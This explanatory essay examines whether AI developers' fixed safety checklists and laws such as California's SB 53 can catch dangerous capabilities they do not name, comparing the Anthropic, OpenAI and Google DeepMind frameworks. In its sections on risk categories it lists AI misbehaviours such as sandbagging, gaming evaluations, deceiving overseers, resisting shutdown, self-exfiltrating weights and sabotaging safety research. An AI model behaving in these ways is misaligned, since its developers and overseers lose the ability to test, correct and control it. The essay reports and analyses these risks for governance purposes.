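# Can fixed safety checklists handle risks from new kinds of AI capability?

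## What is a fixed safety checklist, and what makes a capability new?

Companies that build advanced AI test new models for certain dangers before release, most commonly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each danger, the company designs tests and decides which results would require it to add protections. A fixed checklist is the set of risk categories, tests and pass marks that a developer settles before examining a model. It is usually part of a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does.

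A safety checklist is "fixed" in the sense that reviewers assess a model against the version in force that day. Developers do revise their checklists over time. For example, the Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the framework of Claude's developer Anthropic, went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026.

### How a developer tests for a danger

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are general-purpose, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean that they can perform a wide variety of tasks. These abilities emerge during training, and developers do not build them in one by one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers do not know what a model can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then.

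Testing therefore starts with a judgement about what to look for. Risk managers call this step risk identification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard in defining it as finding, recognising and describing risks. A danger that nobody identifies at this step gets no test of its own later.

For each danger on the list, the developer needs a threat model, which describes how a model's ability could lead to a specific harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one in detail. Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If a model could do this coaching, anyone with access to it could get expert help, and many more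 people could make such a weapon. The developer therefore needs to test whether the model can provide sustained practical coaching, which takes more than knowledge of biology.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The ideal evaluation of the coaching threat would recruit capable people with no relevant expertise, give some of them the model, and count how many produced and released a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, such as laboratory exercises with a safer organism or, far more often, questions about chemistry and biology. The questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that answers them badly is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser. Evaluators learn less from good answers, because a model that gives them may still be bad at coaching someone through the task.

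A capability threshold is the level of an ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment example, the model reaches the threshold when it could give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. The imagined person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Because the tests are rough, a developer can act when a model comes near the threshold.

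### The if-then commitment

A threat model, an evaluation and a threshold together support a promise that if the model can do X, the developer will apply safeguard Y. For the coaching threat, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from extracting the coaching. It must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, well enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or store such a model until it can.

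The form dates from 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that people who feared catastrophe and people who thought it too early to worry could accept the same promise, because it would halt development only where dangerous abilities appeared. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it promised to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models advanced beyond its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve had published one, and nine of those used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

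METR said in 2023 that the scheme works if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate. The scheme also depends on which abilities the list covers. Under an if-then commitment alone, reviewers clear a model unless it fails a listed test by doing well at something dangerous. An ability that isn't on the list can't trigger the commitment.

### Three degrees of novelty

How much of a checklist still works depends on how new the capability is to that checklist.

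The mildest kind of new capability is a higher level of one already on the list. Anthropic's framework long had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In March 2025 Anthropic added another, for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Before then, testers already knew to look for this type of ability, but the framework had no separate threshold for the higher level. A model at that level would probably have crossed the lower threshold too, but the safeguards required there were meant for novices and might not have been enough against a state.

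More of the checklist fails when a model reaches a listed ability by an unforeseen route or combination of abilities, since the checklist includes the harm but not the path to it. Suppose a developer tests for cyberattack skill by having people put questions to the model. A skilled attacker could instead build an agent, a program in which the model plans and acts over many steps with software tools. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) warns that such an agent could be more capable than the attacker using the model directly. A model might also be only moderately good at finding software flaws and at deceiving employees, yet break into a company by doing both. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, criticise current methods for examining abilities in isolation, which leaves out how they interact.

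Barnett and Thiergart explain that a poor score on a substitute test suggests a model is safe only if the model must succeed at the substitute to succeed at the dangerous task. If the model could do the dangerous task in some unforeseen way, a poor score proves little.

The most extreme case is an ability that no category covers. Manipulation was an example for some companies. In METR's comparison of December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had a category for harmful manipulation, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's had none. A model exceptionally good at changing people's beliefs would have met a threshold at only one of the three companies. Manipulation was new only relative to the other two lists, since other people had already thought of it. Nobody can give an example in advance of an ability that no one has thought of. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that risks of that kind might matter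 more than the ones now getting attention.

Broad headings blur these distinctions. A developer that lists "loss of control" can claim to have covered almost anything a model might do on its own initiative. If the heading contains only two narrow tests, most of those behaviors remain untested. The threat models and tests are a better guide to whether an ability is new than the category's title.

### Poor tests and unkept commitments

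Listed risks get through reviews too, for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty.

Sometimes a test measures a model's abilities poorly. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out those abilities, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. A harder problem is that, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

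In other cases the entry on the list is sound, but the developer does not act on it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A model card describes a model's uses, tests, limits and risks. If a developer does not switch on a promised safeguard, that is the same kind of failure, but the consequences are worse than those of a missing disclosure.

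Better tests fix poor testing, and audits or penalties can fix broken commitments, but neither helps with a risk that isn't on the checklist. Even a flawless biology test run by scrupulous staff provides no information about manipulation. An unforeseen route to a risk is harder to classify because it can look like a poor test. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether more effort on the same tasks would have revealed the ability. If so, the test was poor, but if the tasks assumed the wrong route, the capability is new.

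### The completeness assumption

Suppose a safety checklist tests for three dangerous abilities, and a model has a fourth. The model can pass all three tests, with every result correct, and still be unsafe because the checklist doesn't cover the fourth ability.

Getting from one statement to the other requires two more premises, that the tests reveal the listed abilities wherever they are present and that every severe risk falls under some category on the list. The second is the completeness assumption. Barnett and Thiergart discuss it as "comprehensive threat modelling", separately from whether substitute tasks are valid and whether testers have drawn out a model's full ability. They want regulators to make developers state and justify each of these assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate.

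They think the completeness assumption might be defensible for misuse, because evaluators would have to find only the paths that malicious people could find. Evaluators might manage this with help from specialists, though it would be hard if the attacker were a hostile state. The standard is much higher for a model acting on its own, because the model may notice paths that no human evaluator has seen. The assumption is also weaker for misuse when attackers can use a capable model to search for paths, because evaluators then have to anticipate more than people could find on their own.

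Some simple arithmetic shows what an incomplete list costs. Let *c* be the share of severe risk paths that the list covers, and *s* the share of those covered paths that the tests catch. The review catches *c* × *s* of all the paths and misses the rest:

share missed = 1 − *cs* = (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *s*)

On the right, 1 − *c* is the part missed because nobody listed it, and *c*(1 − *s*) is the part that was listed but not caught by the tests. The values below are illustrative.

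| Coverage of the list (*c*) | Catch rate of the tests (*s*) | Missed: not on the list | Missed: on the list, not caught | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 10% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% | 4.75% | 9.75% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If a developer starts from the top row and cuts the error rate of its tests from 5% to 1%, the total falls by 3.6 percentage points. Halving the gap in its list instead, from 10% to 5%, lowers the total by 4.75 points. A one-point rise in *c* or *s* lowers the total by nearly the same amount, but *s* can rise by only 5 points, and even perfect tests would miss the 10% that nobody listed.

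The formula is crude because it counts every path equally and treats unlisted dangers as wholly unprotected. If the list already holds the likeliest and worst dangers, a review will miss a smaller share of expected harm than of paths. The Carnegie Endowment argues that many threat models call for the same safeguards, above all strong security for model weights, and that these would plausibly help against risks no one has yet identified. Jackson and colleagues note that abilities tend to rise together, which suggests that a listed ability will often cross its threshold at about the time an unlisted one appears. Both points have merit, but under an if-then commitment the extra safeguard takes effect only when a listed ability crosses its threshold, so an unlisted ability that arrives alone triggers nothing. Securing the weights also does little about a danger that ordinary users can reach through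 the released product.

A deeper problem is that nobody can measure *c*. Testers can probe *s* by examining a model again with stronger methods and counting what the earlier round missed. To calculate *c*, they would have to know the total number of severe risk paths, including those no one has imagined. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call this radical uncertainty, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies the term to frontier AI. It contrasts frontier AI with the review of new medical treatments, where people often know well what could go wrong.

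Adding items to a checklist helps, but it doesn't show how many are still missing. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that risk catalogues help prevent blind spots but may seem more complete than they are. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and only partial coverage even in cybersecurity, where the catalogues are relatively mature. They conclude that many current risk estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound is useful for deciding which known danger to work on first, but much less useful for deciding that a model is safe to release, which requires an upper bound.

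## How do AI companies decide which risks are on the list?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the dangers they test for. The lists differ, even though the companies build similar models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April 2025 and was still in use in September 2026. Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

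| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Threshold |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Exploratory threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
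| A model acting against its developer's intentions | Threshold | Under research | Lower-level threshold |

Only chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research have a full threshold at all three companies. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, which mattered when it decided how to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. The company says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it handles others through usage rules and separate research. A danger missing from one of these lists may therefore still get attention inside the company, but the company has not published in advance what it will do if that danger reaches a given level.

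### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for adding a risk to its list. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, meaning that it can identify a causal path from an AI capability to severe harm. The risk must be measurable, meaning that an evaluation can closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with tools from before frontier AI, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

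Three categories meet all five of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

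The plausibility criterion excludes any danger that nobody has imagined, because nobody can describe how it would cause harm. The measurability criterion also excludes dangers that people have imagined but can't yet test for, so these can't become Tracked Categories, however bad the potential harm.

The rule makes sense because an if-then commitment needs a test to trigger it. Without one, staff would have only opinions about whether a model had crossed the line. But abilities are hardest to measure when they are new, because it takes time to work out a good test. The rule is therefore most likely to keep an ability off the list while it is new and poorly understood.

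OpenAI treats uncertainty differently once a category is on the list. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. When experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the first model it had put there, and said that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

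The cyberattack category in OpenAI's framework led the company to delay an important product before it was sure that the model was dangerous. But under the same framework, when staff are unsure how to measure an unlisted ability, that uncertainty is a reason to leave it off the list.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was incomplete even for the risks it listed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the revision, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The framework required only that staff halt further development until they had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

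### OpenAI's waiting list

Some abilities fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI puts these into Research Categories, which work as a waiting list. There were five in April 2025:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use
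- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For each research category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, periodically receives the results and considers whether to recommend changing the framework. OpenAI sets no deadline for this work and can release a model before the research is finished.

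A Research Category can still affect a release indirectly. If a model has High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category and also tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI may require proof that the company's protections would still work. This requirement would not apply to a model with the same tendency but no High capability. One possible response to sandbagging is to assume that the model is more capable than its test results suggest.

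Nuclear weapons show how the measurability criterion works in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI moved them from its main list to the waiting list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Those barriers affect how likely the harm is, but secrecy makes the danger harder to assess without reducing it. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse to help people build such weapons, but these tests provide little information about how much a model could help someone who got past the refusal.

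### Google DeepMind's foreseeable paths

Google considers a wide range of risks, drawing on internal lists, its own experts and outside research, and judges where severe harm is most likely to arise. It has chosen four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research together with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Unlike OpenAI, Google has not published a set of criteria for adding a risk to its list.

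Within each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. The minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow those paths becomes a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to less capable models that could cause significant harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could undermine human control.

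Before a new frontier model's first external release, Google assesses how close the model is to each level. A model that reaches none is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and deployment. Google reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe risk scenarios.

Google uses pass by default, a rule that clears a model unless it fails a listed test. This is sound for the scenarios Google's staff have considered, because they derived the capability levels from foreseeable paths to harm, and a model below every level probably can't follow those paths. But scoring below every level is not evidence that a model can't follow a path they didn't foresee.

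Google also promises to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains, and to update its approach as appropriate. It reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. This promise matters, and Google has added a domain since the first version. But the search for new domains is a research programme that runs alongside the release process. If a researcher suspected that a model had a dangerous ability in a fifth domain, the framework has no step at which that suspicion would hold up the release, though Google could still delay the model under safety practices outside the framework.

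OpenAI's process leaves slightly more room for judgement. If a model stays below the cutoffs on its automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend "no further action" or ask for a deeper investigation, and it can consider all the available evidence. But the group is judging whether the model has High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, so a reviewer who noticed something strange outside those categories would have no threshold to compare it with.

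### Anthropic's threat models

Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in stages. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Since February 2026 the company has published Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. A new report is required every three to six months.

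Anthropic has four thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers models that people rely on heavily in important settings and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

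The policy requires each Risk Report to state the criteria Anthropic used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess, and to assess at least those four. Anthropic put the criteria for its first Risk Report in an appendix, so readers can check whether they justify leaving a risk out. But the policy has no fixed criteria for adding a threat model, and Anthropic can choose different ones in the next report.

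For each threat model, Anthropic must describe the risk that remains after its safeguards, then give an overall assessment and explain why the benefits justify that risk. A model does not pass automatically by staying below a threshold. This approach requires more of the company than Google's default does, but the argument still mainly covers the threat models the company has chosen.

Testing can be narrower than the threshold. Anthropic's research automation threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, the company tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit current models. It also says that automated AI research could quickly bring on the other threats. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a model that was exceptional only at robotics research could reach the threshold as written without any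 evaluation detecting it.

### Is Anthropic's threat modelling sufficient?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic directly addressed the possibility that its list was incomplete. The report covered the company's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. For the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions, Anthropic described eight pathways to catastrophe:

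- holding back effort on safety research across the board
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- hiding weaknesses in code for future models to exploit
- corrupting the training data of future models
- escaping with its own weights and running elsewhere
- running undetected inside Anthropic's own systems
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

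Anthropic then divided the expected harm from misaligned models into three parts. With *H* for the total, the division is:

*H* = *H*(listed) + *H*(unlisted) + *H*(engineered)

*H*(listed) is the harm from misalignment that arises naturally in training and leads to catastrophe through one of the eight pathways. *H*(unlisted) is the harm from natural misalignment through any other pathway. *H*(engineered) is the harm from misalignment that a person or another model deliberately introduced.

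Anthropic concluded that *H*(unlisted), the harm from pathways not on its list, is low because its threat modelling is sufficient. Its staff had thought carefully about how misalignment might lead to harm, and the eight pathways covered the possibilities they could think of. For each pathway, the company argued that the harm was unlikely or that it would detect the problem and step in first.

Giving *H*(unlisted) its own term is an improvement because it turns an assumption into a claim that others can criticise. But the support for that claim is weaker, since good defences on eight pathways are not evidence about a ninth. Staff couldn't think of a ninth, which is some evidence that no obvious one exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked and how varied their expertise was. It is also weaker if the model can find pathways that people can't, which is the difficulty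 Barnett and Thiergart raised about models acting on their own.

Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic makes a better argument, that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. If so, monitoring should reveal harmful behaviour wherever Anthropic monitors, even on a pathway nobody listed. But this argument depends on knowing what the models can do, and that has become harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

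The claim also covers only pathways within misalignment, which is one of three threat models in the report. The other two are automated research and chemical and biological weapons. Even if the list of eight pathways were complete, there could still be a catastrophic danger of some other kind.

Outside reviewers can find such gaps. The nonprofit METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It thought the overall argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which is another route to a danger already on the list. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only in limited cases. One is when a report both covers a model past the research automation threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Another is when the Long-Term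 Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for a review.

### Who decides

Company insiders decide what goes on all three lists. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

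At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide how to respond to it. They also propose policy changes, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report and can raise concerns. Google assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't name the people or committee.

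All three companies take advice from outside experts, and OpenAI also draws on governments and industry bodies. An outsider who discovers a new danger can therefore try to persuade them, but none of the frameworks gives an outsider the power to add a category. Adding one can delay a company's own products, and the company itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough. Its decisions may be honest and well informed, but outsiders have little way to check a decision to leave out a danger unless the company publishes its reasons.

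### When does an updated model need a new review?

Developers often change a model after its first release by training it further, connecting it to new tools or making a smaller version. Repeating every test each time would be expensive, so all three companies let some updates rely on earlier tests.

OpenAI applies its framework to every new frontier model it plans to release externally, to agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights. An incremental update needs a review if its capability has increased unexpectedly and significantly. Otherwise, if OpenAI adjusts or shrinks a model that is already below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

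Google fully assesses a later version of a model only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the change could materially undermine its earlier justification for accepting the model's risks. To check for changes, staff look at factors such as the model's size, its origins, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the early warning tests to confirm that the model remains below the listed levels.

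Google's first condition covers new capabilities in general, so it could catch one that nobody expected, but the second condition could then exclude it. Suppose Google cleared the original model because it reached none of the listed levels, and an update adds a dangerous ability outside the four domains. The updated model still reaches none of the levels, so the original justification appears to hold. A cautious reviewer might read the second condition more broadly and order a full assessment, but that assessment would measure the model against the same levels.

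Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Because this rule depends on overall capability, a large general improvement can trigger it even if nobody knows which danger will follow. The rule for models used only internally is narrower. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis if such a model poses risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. Other new dangers in an internal model would not trigger the requirement.

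These rules work best when danger increases with general ability. They are less reliable when an update barely changes a model's benchmark scores but gives it a new skill, or when a new tool lets people use an old skill in a new way. OpenAI's rule about changes in use covers part of this problem.

### How the lists have changed

The companies have added, removed and redefined categories several times.

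| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes its first framework, which includes persuasion, nuclear weapons and model autonomy |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Adds AI research and downgrades autonomous replication |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion, moves nuclear weapons to its waiting list and makes AI self-improvement a category of its own |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation |
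| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds lower levels for CBRN weapons and misalignment |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clarifies its AI research threshold |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Includes manipulation in a second framework, written to meet legal requirements |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Revises its AI research threshold again |

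Companies disagree most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI dropped it from its framework in April 2025, saying that the framework was for severe harms as the company defined them and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and said it would continue to ban political manipulation and investigate influence operations. It did not say which criteria persuasion failed. The most likely are severity and the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because the effects of manipulation tend to build up slowly and are hard to count in deaths or dollars.

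Five months later, Google DeepMind added the ability that OpenAI had removed. Its threshold covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent, and has kept working on the definition. OpenAI excluded the ability because it fell short of the company's criteria, which avoids a threshold that nobody knows how to apply. But listing it provisionally, as Google did, gives testers a reason to develop the missing evaluation, and seems better suited to an ability that is still poorly understood.

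OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again in May 2026, when it announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It defines capability levels for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

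Anthropic and OpenAI have both downgraded autonomous replication on their risk lists. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly because it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had decided that the ability, at the level first considered, did not require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. OpenAI moved the same ability to its waiting list six months later because the threat model was not mature enough. A list that could only grow would eventually waste testers' time, but when a company drops a threshold, a model that reaches the old level no longer triggers the attached safeguards.

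Anthropic has also changed what its thresholds mean. By July 2026 it had replaced its March 2025 threshold for helping state weapons programmes with one for helping well-funded teams that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of causing a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic said its May 2026 revision was meant to match the threat more closely. Its policy's thresholds now name only chemical and biological weapons, while the earlier ones also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

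The AI research threshold has been harder to define. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the existing threshold. That month it replaced the threshold with one based on compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers found this ambiguous because it could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI improves. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of improvement.

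Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold increase in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, giving an increase of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, whereas doubling the 9-fold increase would give only 18-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve either, because more research effort does not produce proportionally more progress.

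In July Anthropic considered another case, in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but progress from other sources slows down, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the purpose was to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady rate might continue. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model can also cross it by replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, but short of that, AI could come to do much of the research without crossing the threshold.

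Such changes could reflect learning, or a wish to avoid a threshold that a model is about to reach. Anthropic publishes each version with a log of changes, so outsiders can judge for themselves. Either way, a threshold that staff must reinterpret as models approach it offers less protection than a fixed number would suggest. Anthropic has listed and studied AI research as a danger since 2024, and there would be even less initial agreement about what to measure for a new danger.

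OpenAI's December 2023 framework had five key elements, including tracking known risks through evaluations and continually searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk not yet identified. Version 2 does not use the phrase, and its log of twelve changes does not mention the removal. It opens with OpenAI's belief that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. OpenAI still reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant, reconsiders the whole framework at least once a year, and has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. These procedures let OpenAI respond to evidence of a new danger, but the framework no longer commits the company to searching for unidentified ones.

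OpenAI plans to revise the framework again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It described closer monitoring, stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and tighter security. Monitoring might catch some harmful actions outside the Tracked Categories, since it examines what a model does. The announcement did not include a new search for unlisted risks.

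## What do AI laws require for risks they do not name?

California and the European Union both require developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, so companies no longer fully control which risks go on their lists. California's law covers only the dangers it defines, while the EU's code of practice names four and also requires developers to look for others.

### California's closed definition

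California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework for managing "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that phrase determines which risks they must look for.

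AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of these things:

- helping someone as well as an expert could to make or use a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon
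- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes some harms, such as those from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

This definition is much broader for a model acting alone than for a person using one. If an unsupervised model could commit mass murder, any method would count, even a completely new one. But if a person is directing the model, the law covers little besides the four kinds of weapon. The examples below are hypothetical and assume that the harm is large enough.

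| New capability | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a power grid on its own | Yes | It is an unsupervised cyberattack |
| A model helps a hacker who directs each step of the same attack | Probably not | A human is supervising |
| A model designs a new kind of conventional weapon for a terrorist | Probably not | Help with weapons counts only for the four listed kinds |
| A model gradually persuades many people to harm themselves | Probably not | Persuasion is not listed, and there is no single incident |
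| A model greatly speeds up AI research | Not by itself | It counts only if it leads to a listed kind of incident |
| A model escapes and kills people in a way nobody predicted | Probably | It has evaded control, but the risk must have been foreseeable |

The last example is uncertain because the statute does not define "foreseeable". A developer might have to foresee only that a model could escape and do harm, or also roughly how.

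Developers may add other dangers to their frameworks, but SB 53 does not require them to search for any. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk.

The legislature expected incident reports to alert the government when dangerous new capabilities emerged. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that discovers an unlisted dangerous ability during testing would usually not have to report it.

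The law's whistleblower protections have a similar gap. They cover safety staff who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An employee who discloses some other danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

California's law also has no routine process for adding risks to its list. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those definitions determine who must comply, but the review does not cover the list of risks.

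New York's RAISE Act has the same problem. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act uses essentially the same definition of catastrophic risk, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules. The regulator might use that power to ask companies how they look for new risks, but the list of risks is in the statute.

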